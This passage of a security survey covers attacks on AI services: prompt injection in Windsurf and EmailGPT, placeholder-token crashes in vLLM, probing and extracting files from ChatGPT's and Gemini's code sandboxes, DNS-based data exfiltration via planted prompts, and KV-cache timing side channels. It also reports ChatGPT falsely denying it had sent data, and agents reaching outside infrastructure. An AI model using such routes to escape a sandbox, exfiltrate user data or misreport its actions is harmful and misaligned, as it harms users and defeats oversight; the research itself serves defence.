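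The system prompt helped the researcher find the tool, but the data leaked because the tool needed no approval. A second attack in the same report relied on Windsurf displaying images from untrusted websites. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes an attack that uses the same web tool but not a leaked prompt. Hiding the system prompt would have left both the web tool and the image display open to attack. Tenable suggested that Windsurf require approval for the tool, but no fix was available when Tenable published its advisory on October 14, 2025.

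The second case, CVE-2024-5184, concerns EmailGPT, a browser extension that drafts emails with OpenAI's models. Alshehri (2024) reports in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* that any user could make the service reveal its system prompt or carry out unrelated requests. He lists the harms as loss of intellectual property, denial of service and the cost of repeated paid requests to OpenAI, and does not mention stolen emails.

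The leak and the unwanted requests both result from the same weakness. An attacker could run up the bill without seeing the system prompt, and stricter usage limits would reduce that cost even if the prompt leaked. The denial of service is not evidence that a prompt crashed a server. The advisory's severity score of 6.5 out of 10 counts only the loss of confidentiality, with no effect on availability. MITRE's *Prompt Injection in EmailGPT* (2024), the official CVE record, listed no known exploitation in June 2024. The developers never replied to Alshehri's team, which recommended removing the software.

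Leaked instructions can still help an attacker prepare. In separate tests on coding assistants, researchers extracted valid system prompts from 19 of 25 combinations of assistant and model. They used the security rules in those prompts to write a second attack on the assistants' tools, which let them run their own commands.

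## Text that crashed the inference server

Ordinary software handles a prompt before the model processes it, and some of that software counts, copies or looks things up according to what the prompt contains. In vLLM, the open-source inference server, two faults in such software let an attacker crash or slow the service by sending text that imitates placeholders, the special tokens that mark where a picture, video or recording belongs in a prompt.

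Safety training gives no protection here, because the damage happens before the model generates anything.

### A placeholder with no picture behind it

A model that accepts pictures receives them as part of the token sequence. One component divides the picture into a grid of small patches and converts them into numbers, and the server reserves a run of positions in the sequence for the result. *Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, describes a fault in the inference server vLLM that occurs when those positions have no picture to fill them, and traces it to the way vLLM marks the positions. For Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that accept images and video, vLLM represents an attached video by a short piece of marker text in the prompt. A user can type the same text, and after tokenisation the server can't distinguish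 it from its own placeholder.

The server then works out a position for every token. Ordinary words only need a running count, but a patch of a picture or video needs a time, a row and a column. vLLM calculates these from a list of grid sizes, with one entry (t, h, w) for each item of media. It counted the placeholders in the token sequence, c, and read that many entries from the list. If the list has g entries, this works only when

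c ≤ g.

When a message contains no media, the list of media entries is empty. If the user types a single media placeholder in that message, the code tries to read the list's first entry, which raises an error that vLLM had no code to handle.

OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, carries the full advisory, *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026). The advisory describes a test on vLLM 0.10.0 with the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. One text-only request produced a general server error, and the log showed the failed lookup. In some deployments, the worker process that runs the model also exited, and capacity stayed reduced until someone restarted it by hand. One request could therefore cause anything from a single failed answer to an outage for other users, and the advisory doesn't explain why the outcome varies.

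According to the official record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the flaw (CVE-2026-44222) affects versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0, and only models whose code uses these grid lists. A server that runs a text-only model doesn't perform the lookup that fails.

Anyone can confirm from the code that the imitated marker caused the crash. Without it, c is zero and the server never reads the list, whatever else the message contains. The book experiments, by contrast, left open whether respelling mattered or just the number of attempts.

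### Whether the attacker needs an account

The advisory describes the dangerous prompts as unauthenticated, meaning that the sender doesn't have to log in. Yet its severity score of 6.5 out of 10 assumes an attacker with low privileges, such as an ordinary customer account. The score comes from a standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, it is

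score = 6.42 × impact + 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × interaction,

rounded up to one decimal place. A complete loss of availability with no other harm gives an impact of 0.56. An attack over a network has a reach of 0.85, an easy attack has a complexity value of 0.77, and one that needs no action from a victim has an interaction value of 0.85. The value for privileges is 0.62 if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 0.85 if not. The first case gives 3.60 + 2.84, which rounds up to 6.5, and the second gives 3.60 + 3.89, or 7.5.

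Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* lists both scores for another vLLM flaw, 6.5 from Red Hat and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The two assessments differ only in the privileges they assume an attacker needs.

The difference moves a flaw from "medium" to "high", since the high band starts at 7.0. This probably explains some of the confusion over CVE-2026-44222. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) shows a medium score of 6.5 on the same page as the advisory's text, which rates the severity as high. Red Hat's bug tracker entry, *vLLM* (2026), also lists the flaw as high.

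Each assumption fits some deployments. A vLLM server installed with default settings requires no login, according to OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), an advisory on a separate flaw. A company that sells access to a model will normally require users to have accounts. The score of 6.5 is appropriate for that company, but it understates the risk for someone who has left a default installation open to the internet.

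### Crashes in other servers

Ding and colleagues tried similar text on other inference software. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the first request corrupted the server's internal state and a second one crashed the GPU worker. In Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, a single request to Google's Gemma 3 model caused a memory access outside the permitted range and crashed the engine.

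The abstract of *Token Injection* (Black Hat, 2025) adds SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI server to the list of affected systems, along with hosted platforms such as Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, Meta AI and OpenRouter. Some engines crashed entirely, while others failed only for the user who had sent the text. The second outcome is much less serious because an attacker gains little by interrupting their own conversation.

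The slides list how the developers had responded by the time of the talk.

| Developer or product | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Fixed |
| vLLM | August 2025 | Fixed |
| NVIDIA | August 2025 | Fixed |
| Microsoft | August 2025 | Fixed |
| Meta | August 2025 | Users can only deny service to themselves |
| MLX | August 2025 | Not a vulnerability |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI, Ollama | August 2025 | No response |

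Ding and colleagues call the attack universal, which goes further than their evidence. The vLLM case is the best documented, because the advisory identifies the code, the version and the model, and anyone can repeat the test. The slides also show the failing code in TensorRT-LLM. Ding and colleagues demonstrate the attack on hosted platforms but don't measure how many customers one request affected. Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft made fixes, so they evidently accepted that something was wrong, but the fixes don't show whether the fault could have taken down a shared service.

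The date of vLLM's fix is also unclear. The 2025 slides list the problem as fixed, but the official record, which MITRE published in May 2026, lists every version before 0.20.0 as affected. The release notes for version 0.20.0 mention one security fix, for an unrelated problem, and new position code for three other families of image models. Perhaps the developers repaired the Qwen code first and the other models later, but nothing in the notes connects the new code to this flaw. Operators would do better to rely on the official version range than on the slides.

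### Why the protective setting did not help

Hugging Face's tokenisers have a setting meant to treat typed markers as ordinary text, but Ding and colleagues found that almost no open model has it switched on. When they switched it on, the inference software failed to start.

A likely reason is that the server relies on the tokeniser to turn placeholder text into special tokens, which the setting prevents. If vLLM adds its own placeholders as text, a setting that applies to the whole prompt would disable them along with the forged ones.

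Ding and colleagues recommend removing special tokens from user input. The server would have to do this before adding its own placeholders. Like other marker filters, this would damage legitimate messages that quote a marker. Checking that c ≤ g before the lookup avoids this damage. A message with too many placeholders would then get an ordinary error, and other users wouldn't notice. However, the check prevents only this crash, and forged markers could still confuse the model in other ways.

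### What the crash gave the attacker

The official record for CVE-2026-44222 lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. The failed request returns an error message that contains no model weights or training text. Chat markers can make a model output training data, but this request fails before the model generates any text.

Ding and colleagues also built a fuzzer, a program that automatically sends large numbers of unusual inputs, to search for ways to read or manipulate other users' conversations. They found none, but they regard the question as open because they couldn't see the services' internal code during the search.

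They also suggest that the crashes could lead to further exploitation. This is most plausible for Ollama, because attackers can sometimes use an access outside permitted memory to read data or run code. But nobody has shown that this fault can be used that way, and many such errors never lead to more than a crash. The vLLM error is much less concerning because Python stops a failed list lookup before it touches any other memory.

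### Why a tenfold longer input cost a hundredfold

Placeholders caused a different problem in vLLM's code for Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts pictures and sound. A recording takes up many positions in the token sequence, so the server has to replace its single placeholder with the right number of tokens. vLLM replaced placeholders one at a time, copying the entire prompt into a new list each time.

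Suppose a prompt consists of n placeholders and each expands to m tokens. After i replacements the list has n + i(m − 1) entries, so the total number of entries the server copies is

Σ [n + i(m − 1)], for i from 1 to n, which is about n²(m + 1) / 2.

In the simplest case, where m = 1, the number of copying steps is n². A prompt with 1,000 placeholders takes a million steps, and one with 10,000 takes 100 million, because it needs ten times as many replacements and each replacement copies a list ten times as long. A larger m raises both totals but leaves the hundredfold ratio almost unchanged.

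The advisory, OSV's *phi4mm* (2026), gives the same figure of about 100 million operations for 10,000 placeholders and reports run times for seven input sizes. The last column is calculated from them.

| Input size | Run time, in seconds | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | – |
| 200 | 0.007 | 3.5 times |
| 400 | 0.028 | 4.0 times |
| 800 | 0.136 | 4.9 times |
| 1,600 | 0.616 | 4.5 times |
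| 3,200 | 2.707 | 4.4 times |
| 6,400 | 11.854 | 4.4 times |

The advisory calls this growth exponential in one place and quadratic in another, and the figures fit quadratic growth better. Under quadratic growth, doubling the input multiplies the time by four, and the measured increases are close to that, though slightly higher. Under exponential growth, the multiplier would get larger with each doubling. At a hundredfold increase, an input of 64,000 would take about 1,185 seconds, or 20 minutes, if the server accepted an input that long.

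The fix is to work out all the replacements first and write the new list once. Each token is then copied only once, so 10,000 placeholders take about 10,000 steps when m = 1.

MITRE's *vLLM phi4mm* (2025) lists versions 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.8.5 as affected. It classifies the flaw under inefficient regular expressions (patterns used to search text), and Red Hat's page likewise describes crafted inputs that make a regular expression backtrack too much. But the fault is in code that copies a list, so anyone who relied on the category would look in the wrong code.

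Like the crash, this attack requires the markers, because the server doesn't replace ordinary words and so never recopies the list for them. But the crash took only one short message, while this attack needs a great many markers, so a limit on prompt length reduces the harm considerably. The evidence is also somewhat weaker, because the advisory infers from timings of the faulty code that an attacker could exhaust a server's processor and memory, and doesn't report a test in which other users lost service.

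### Denial of service without strange text

In CVE-2025-62426, vLLM let users send chat template settings with a request and applied them before checking that the template expected them. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2026) explains that one such setting made the server convert text to tokens at the wrong stage, in the part of the program that receives everyone's requests. A large enough message kept that part busy, and all other requests had to wait. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.5 up to but not including 0.11.1. The message could be plain English, which a filter for odd text would not catch.

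Some crashes depend on a pattern of requests rather than the content of any one request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026) describes a crash in speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model guesses the next tokens and the large model checks them. Under a certain pattern of valid requests, vLLM produced a token number just outside the vocabulary, changed it to −1 and passed it to the small model, and this crashed the engine. The invalid number came from the server's own bookkeeping, not from a special token typed by a user.

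A server can also work as intended and still slow down if the model writes for too long. *ThinkTrap* presents a method of searching for prompts that make commercial models produce very long or even endless answers. Generating these answers uses up computing capacity, whereas the placeholder faults did their damage while the server prepared the input. A cap on answer length would therefore limit the *ThinkTrap* attack but would not help against the placeholder faults.

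### A video that could run commands

The closest case to a prompt taking over a server is CVE-2026-22778, which has a severity score of 9.8. It affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. It combined two flaws, neither of which involved text that imitates control tokens.

The first flaw disclosed a memory address. Operating systems place parts of a program at random locations in memory, so an attacker who corrupts the memory can't predict where anything is. When a user sent vLLM an invalid image, the image library produced an error message containing one of these locations, and vLLM returned the message to the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, this left an attacker with about eight possible locations to guess from instead of four billion.

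The second flaw was in the software vLLM used to decode video. A malformed video could make the decoder write past the end of its allotted memory. An attacker who also knew the leaked address could use this to run commands on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies the decoder flaw as CVE-2025-9951 and notes that the attack on vLLM depends on it.

According to the full advisory in OSV's database, the attack worked only on servers running a model that accepts video. The attacker sent the server the address of a malicious video, which the server then downloaded and decoded. A default installation required no login, and setting an access key didn't prevent the attack, because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key.

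The decoder failed before the model received the video, and it would have failed in the same way in any other program that used it to open the file. The prompt's text only pointed to the video, so respelling or encoding the text would have added nothing to the attack.

The consequences would have been far worse than a crash, because someone who can run commands on the server can probably copy the model's weights and read other users' prompts. They usually can't reach the training files, which are stored elsewhere.

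### Flaws that need no prompt, and attacks in practice

Other serious flaws in this kind of software don't require a prompt. In 2025, the security company Oligo gave the name ShadowMQ to unsafe code that developers had copied between several inference servers. The code accepted Python objects over a network connection, and anyone who could reach that connection could send an object that ran commands when the server unpacked it. Another flaw, CVE-2026-7482, exposes the contents of an Ollama server's memory. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, has had several serious flaws, and attackers have exploited one.

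Nobody seems to have confirmed an attack of that sort using placeholder text. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed CVE-2026-44222 on May 13, 2026, the day after publication, and entered "none" for exploitation. In mid-May, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) showed that the flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and put the predicted chance of exploitation below 1 percent. For CVE-2025-46560, CISA noted in April 2025 that a proof of concept existed but recorded no attacks. Orca Security, writing soon after the video flaw was disclosed in February 2026, knew of no publicly confirmed exploitation of it.

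These assessments date from the first days or weeks after each disclosure, so they can't rule out later attacks. Whoever entered "none" also seems to have done little investigation, because the advisory for that flaw already contained a working request. An operator who found the failed lookup in a log could easily mistake it for an ordinary bug, restart the worker and never report it.

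## Prompts that explored the code sandbox behind a chatbot

The placeholder faults in inference servers let an attacker crash a service but revealed almost nothing about it. Users can look at a real machine much more easily through a chatbot that can run code, because a program in the sandbox can list the sandbox's files.

A model needs a code tool to report real file names and contents, and without one it can only invent them. Even with the tool, its answer can be false, because it may write what a command would typically print without running the command. Anyone using such an answer as evidence has to confirm that the code ran or obtain something the model could not have made up.

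*Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, an independent exploration of ChatGPT's sandbox, describes how its author recovered the source code of the program that connects ChatGPT to its Python interpreter. One file was too long for a single answer, so the author asked for it in pieces of about 5,000 bytes and joined them by hand. The code had large blocks of spaces where programmers usually write comments, as if someone had blanked out the comments before installing it. A model inventing a program would be unlikely to include such gaps or to keep the code consistent over so many answers.

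### The boundaries of a sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage that harmful code can do, whether the code comes from a user or from someone who has tricked the model. It restricts access to files, running processes, network connections, credentials such as access keys, and other users' data.

ChatGPT's sandbox is a container, which has its own files and processes but usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on the same machine. According to Trend Micro, a security company, ChatGPT starts a container running Debian, a version of Linux, when a conversation involves code or an uploaded file. A small web server inside the container receives code from the system that runs the model. The model's weights are on that system, so a complete list of the container's files would not include them.

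The container's network restrictions have some deliberate exceptions. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) found that Python code in the container could not make general connections to the internet. Package managers could still download and install software libraries through OpenAI's internal servers, and a special tool could download files from some public web addresses. OpenAI has to check that each route carries only the intended traffic.

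Some of these routes require credentials, which any code in the container may be able to read. Operators should therefore assume that users can obtain these credentials, and should limit the credentials' access to what the task requires.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes a flaw in how ChatGPT isolated GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that people can build and share. Each user had a separate container, but all the GPTs a user ran shared that container. A GPT built by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files the user had stored while working with another GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

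### ChatGPT's container

Also in May 2024, ChatGPT returned an error about a missing directory while Marco Figueroa was using it to rework some Python code. The error made him wonder whether ChatGPT had run the code on a real machine. Figueroa manages bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for generative AI.

*Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, 2024) describes asking ChatGPT, in a few plain words, for a list of files. Figueroa expected ChatGPT to explain a bare Linux command instead of running it. ChatGPT returned the list, which led him to a directory of OpenAI's internal files. He could also upload a Python script, run it, move it to another directory and check that it had arrived.

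None of this required obfuscation. Figueroa calls his requests prompt injection, but that term usually means inserting instructions that override the developer's. He was asking ChatGPT to use a tool that OpenAI had given it.

There is good evidence that the files were real. Figueroa and Trend Micro both identified the same Debian release, and the web server's code was also recovered independently, which confirms that ChatGPT can read files in the container. OpenAI's bug bounty rules also list signs that researchers can use to recognise the sandbox, such as the name of its user account or a kernel version from 2016. Those signs would make no sense if ChatGPT were inventing the output of the commands used to check them.

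Figueroa had hoped for a reward of up to $20,000, but the rules exclude Python code that runs inside the sandbox. To qualify, a researcher has to show that the code escaped, for instance by reading protected kernel data. Figueroa did not report an escape. He opened a file from a different account, but only after sharing the conversation that contained it, so this isn't evidence that users could read strangers' files.

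He also got GPTs to output their system prompts and the reference files their builders had uploaded. For some builders, this could be the most harmful of his findings, because they may have uploaded private documents without realising that users could download them. But reading these files gave no access to the model's training data.

According to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, OpenAI argued that this access was all by design, while Figueroa objected that these were not documented features. Both could be right, since a company can allow something without documenting it. In practice, the access matters if the container holds secrets, and Figueroa doesn't identify any in OpenAI's own files. Dark Reading goes too far in describing the result as access to the inner workings of the language model, since Figueroa saw instructions, uploaded documents and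 the sandbox's files, but not the model's weights.

OpenAI treated the access as a feature, so it had no flaw to fix. Reading the container's files reveals real information about part of OpenAI's system, but that alone is not a security breach.

### Google's source material in Gemini's sandbox

The Gemini case began similarly, but the researchers found files that Google had not meant to release. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes work that Carta and Justin Gardner did in Las Vegas in 2024, at an event where Google invited researchers to attack its AI products. Google gave them early access to the next version of Gemini.

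The researchers asked Gemini for a Python program that prints a greeting. The website had a button to run the program in a sandbox, and they found that they could replace the program with their own before pressing it. They could then run any Python code that the sandbox allowed, without having to prompt the model for it. The opening request was in plain English, and obfuscating it would not have helped.

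Google's sandbox used gVisor, a layer of software between a program and the computer's kernel. When a program asks the operating system to open a file, for example, gVisor intercepts the request and handles it with its own limited set of functions. This gives the program fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the kernel. In the discussion thread *We hacked Gemini's Python sandbox and leaked its source code*, a commenter who claimed to work on the system confirmed that it used gVisor, but said they were not speaking for their employer.

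Google offered $100,000 for an escape from the sandbox, and Carta knew of nobody who had managed one. A member of Google's security team suggested looking for data inside the sandbox instead. The researchers wrote code to list the files and found a 579-megabyte program file.

Getting the file out took several hours. The sandbox blocked every outside connection they tried, and printing the whole file at once made it hang. They therefore printed the file in pieces of about 10 megabytes, which comes to roughly 58 pieces, and joined them on their own computer. They used Base64 because a program file contains bytes that don't display as text. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the full file would take up

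579 × 4/3 = 772 megabytes.

The encoding only made the file printable. It was not an obfuscated prompt, and the researchers did not need it to get past the model or a filter.

The file unpacked into directories from Google's internal code repository, including code that let Gemini call services such as Google Flights. The output came directly from the sandbox, and a chatbot could not have invented a 579-megabyte program that unpacks correctly. Google's security team also examined the findings with the researchers during the event.

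The team explained that it had approved the Python code for public exposure well before launch. The code had looked confidential partly because it contained a string for detecting attempts to print it, which Google had left in even though it no longer needed to keep the code private. The source code in the title of Carta's report was therefore internal material that Google had deliberately exposed.

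The actual leak was in the same file, which contained definitions of the messages that Google's internal systems exchange, including the categories Google uses to classify user data and the formats of its security credentials. Carta reports that Google treats these definitions as highly confidential. They contained no user data, and the definition of a credential doesn't let anyone log in, although it could help an attacker understand how Google's systems connect to each other.

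Google traced the leak to an automatic step in building the sandbox's program. This step adds security definitions whenever it detects that a program may need them to enforce internal rules. The sandbox did not need them, but the step added them anyway. Carta explains the cause but not the repair.

### Attempts to reach Google's other systems

Gemini's sandbox had no internet connection, but it could exchange messages with Google's servers. When a user asked about flights, Gemini could write a program that sent a request through this internal channel and received the result. The researchers learned the format of these messages from the leaked definitions and used it to write their own requests and call Google's tools directly.

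Sandboxes that Gemini started while working on a task could use services that were unavailable to those started with the website's button. The researchers tried to get the first kind by inserting instructions into the step where Gemini plans its work. With help from Google's security team, they occasionally got what appeared to be a sandbox with more access.

This was the only stage where a prompt's wording could affect what the researchers reached. Carta describes it as prompt injection and does not mention altered spelling or encoding. The result also depended on chance, because a model can produce different plans for the same request.

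The researchers hoped to use this sandbox to reach a function that might read files on Google's internal machines. Google checked and found that the sandbox could not call that function, so the researchers had used tools outside the sandbox only through a channel that Google had built for that purpose. Google treated the sandbox's requests as untrusted and filtered them. The researchers did not read any files on the machines outside the sandbox.

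### Data that left ChatGPT's container

Figueroa and Carta mostly explored sandboxes they had started themselves. A more serious risk is that an attacker could use a victim's sandbox to steal the victim's data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw that made this possible.

ChatGPT's container could not open ordinary internet connections, but it could look up domain names. A program could hide data in these lookups, which can pass through other servers to one that an attacker controls. This was a side channel, because OpenAI provided the lookups for finding addresses, not for sending data. Data could also travel back to the container, so an attacker could send it commands and receive the results.

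The victim first had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a GPT that contained one. ChatGPT could then send the attacker the victim's messages, text from uploaded files or its own conclusions, without the approval it normally requests before sending data to an outside service. In a demonstration, a GPT acting as a personal doctor sent out a patient's name and its medical assessment.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said it had not, although their server had already received the data.

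Check Point Research does not report that the prompt had to be obfuscated. It suggests that an attacker could present the prompt as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features. In the second case, a victim might expect the prompt to contain strange text and paste it in without suspicion. Obfuscation could then help deceive the victim, whether or not it affected the model.

OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already discovered the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of malicious use, while Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. These accounts are compatible, because victims would have had little reason to report an attack that was invisible in their conversations.

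On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research disclosed a second flaw, in the boundary between accounts. Containers belonging to different accounts could not communicate directly, but they could all reach the same internal service for software packages. According to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials in each container let code read the information stored there and change some of it, so one account could leave a message for another.

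TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the researchers confirmed this by storing a value from one account's container and reading it from another's. They then used the channel to make a victim's ChatGPT session retrieve email from a connected Gmail account and pass it to an attacker's account.

The attack worked only if the victim's session first received a planted instruction, through a copied prompt, a shared conversation or a GPT. The attacker could then reach only what that session already had permission to use. If the victim had not connected Gmail to ChatGPT, the attack could not have exposed their email, although it might still have exposed their conversation and uploaded files. TechRadar's title could give the wrong impression that an attacker could choose any user and read their mail.

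eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down the internal service involved, and that the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point Research completed its report. The published accounts describe hidden instructions that didn't need altered spelling or encoding. An instruction can be hidden just by being in a GPT's settings, where the victim doesn't see it.

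In July 2026, experimental agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached real infrastructure at Hugging Face, but they were not acting on a user's obfuscated prompt.

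## Measuring a model service with ordinary prompts

A customer can learn about a model service by timing its replies and, on some services, by reading the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Researchers have used response times to find out whether another customer recently sent a particular text, and token probabilities to recover part of a commercial model's weights. Neither method requires disguising text, running code on the service, or tricking the model into breaking a rule.

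Response times are a side channel, like the domain lookups that carried data out of ChatGPT's container. Token probabilities are an intended output, but they revealed more than the developers expected.

### Why a cached prompt returns sooner

An inference server caches intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which later tokens use when they attend to that token. In the models behind chatbots, each token attends only to the tokens before it, so two prompts with the same opening have the same keys and values up to the point where they differ. A server that has stored them doesn't have to compute them again, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner.

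vLLM stores these results in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule as

h₀ = H(tokens in block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j).

Each label depends on the one before it, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cached prompt that begins "The quick brown fox jumps". A prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" could reuse the first four words, but one that begins "A quick brown fox jumps" could reuse nothing.

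Obfuscation is counterproductive here because changing one letter near the start of a prompt usually changes its tokens, so the prompt no longer matches the text the attacker is looking for.

Many prompts start the same way, so operators can reply faster by sharing one cache among all customers. In tests with Llama 2 70B, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each user a separate cache increased the time to the first token by 8.3 to 38.9 percent. But when the cache is shared, a fast reply to text a customer has never sent before suggests that someone else has sent it.

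### How the audit detected shared caches

Gu and colleagues tested for this with their own accounts. One account played the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and the researchers timed the reply. For comparison, they timed the replies to prompts of new random letters.

The prompts used random letters because each letter counts as a single token, which keeps the prompts equally long, and because a random prompt is almost certainly not in the cache already. The letters were not meant to disguise anything. Someone spying on real customers would send ordinary text, such as a document they suspect a competitor is using.

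If the service doesn't share its cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the moment when the possibly cached replies are furthest ahead:

D = max over t of [F_cached(t) − F_new(t)],

where each F(t) is the share of replies that have arrived by time t.

Suppose an auditor measures five replies of each kind, in milliseconds:

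| Prompt | Response times |
|---|---|
| Possibly cached | 180, 190, 200, 210, 260 |
| New | 240, 270, 280, 290, 300 |

By 210 milliseconds, four of the five possibly cached replies and none of the new ones have arrived, so D = 0.8. If caching had no effect, all 252 ways of dividing these ten times into two groups of five would be equally likely. Ten of them give a D of at least 0.8, so the probability of a result this strong by chance is 10/252, or about 4 percent. An auditor would report a shared cache if they accept a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but not if they accept only 1 percent.

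A threshold of 5 percent is too lenient for a survey of many companies. If 17 providers were each tested once and none cached anything, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58 percent. Gu and colleagues set the threshold at one in 100 million and collected 250 timings of each kind. With that many measurements, a D of about 0.27 meets this threshold, so the test can detect caching even when the two sets of timings overlap considerably.

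### What the audit found

The tests took place in September and October 2024. Seven of the eight providers that cached prompts shared the cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did this with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. For the chat models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

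A negative result doesn't prove that a provider had no cache. DeepSeek reported in its replies how many tokens came from its cache, yet the researchers found no difference in its response times.

The audit's task was also easier than a spy's, because it only had to show that caching happened somewhere in hundreds of measurements, while a spy has to judge a single reply. The fastest replies almost always came from the cache, but many cached replies took as long as new ones, so a spy could learn little from a slow reply.

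Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the cache sharing in its embedding model.

Timing also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without using the tokens after it, assuming the model is a transformer, like nearly all language models. Otherwise, the service could not reuse cached work from the start of one prompt for another prompt with a different ending. OpenAI had not disclosed this part of the design. An attacker could learn it from a single account, even if customers didn't share a cache.

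### Shared caches behind resellers

The providers' fixes depend on telling customers apart. Many developers buy access through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which forwards their requests to model companies under its own credentials. A model company may then see thousands of customers as one.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the audit on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Accounts that contacted the providers directly no longer shared a cache, including at Fireworks, where Gu and colleagues had found sharing a year earlier. Through OpenRouter's default mode, accounts shared a cache at all three. The evidence was strongest for Groq, whose replies indicated cached text in every test, and for Fireworks, where the timing difference was far larger than chance would explain. OpenAI's replies indicated cached text in only 4.8 percent of tests. The sharing disappeared when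 customers gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials. Fahey reported the sharing to OpenRouter, which acknowledged the report and asked to see the code but did not reply after he gave it access.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested more of these services, mostly without timing responses. Providers often state how many input tokens they read from the cache, because those tokens cost less. In the test, customer A sends a long text, customer B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated text. With five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI, the four replies listed 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens, in that order. The first zero shows that the text wasn't already cached, and the last rules out a service that reports cached tokens for everything. The 1,408 cached tokens in B's first reply must therefore have come from A's request.

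None of the five gateways gives each customer a separate credential by default. Among 28 popular models on OpenRouter, the researchers found sharing between accounts for 12, no sharing on the path they tested for one, and inconclusive results for 11. They did not test the other four.

A match shows that some customer behind the same credential recently sent the text, but not which customer. That can still help an attacker who, for example, has extracted a supposed system prompt and sends it through the same gateway. A match would show that an application uses those words. The attacker must already have the text, and it must be long, because providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens.

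### Recovering a prompt from the cache

To read an unknown prompt, an attacker could start from a known opening, try every plausible next token, keep the one that matches the cache, and repeat. Gu and colleagues tried this on commercial services without success. They could not reliably detect the effect of one more cached token, and a single wrong token breaks every later match. Each guess also enters the cache, so testing it again may detect only the attacker's own first attempt.

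This kind of attack has worked under more favourable conditions. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on SGLang, which matches cached text token by token. The attack assumes a scheduling policy that moves requests with the longest cached opening to the front of the queue. The attacker sends several requests that differ only in the next token and sees which one the server answers first. This order is easier to read than a difference of a few milliseconds.

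On a test server running Llama 2 13B, the attack recovered all or part of the user's input 99 percent of the time when the attacker knew the application's template. It succeeded 95 percent of the time without that knowledge. In one case with a known template, 60 requests were enough to reveal a user's gender, age, weight and height.

The attack depends on how the server is set up and how busy it is. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that SGLang 0.5.16 handles requests in arrival order by default, which would remove the signal that Wu and colleagues used. The victim's text must also still be in memory, and the attacker's guesses and other users' requests push old text out. In the simulated attacks of *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), which used timing instead of order, each recovered token took more than 200 measurements on average. According to Gu and colleagues,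 those tests also ran without network delay and cleared the cache between measurements, which an outside customer can't do.

A server that matches whole blocks is harder to attack. On vLLM, an attacker may have to guess 16 tokens at once. Even with only four plausible choices for each token, that makes 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Forms with a few blanks are much easier to guess, because the attacker already knows most of each block.

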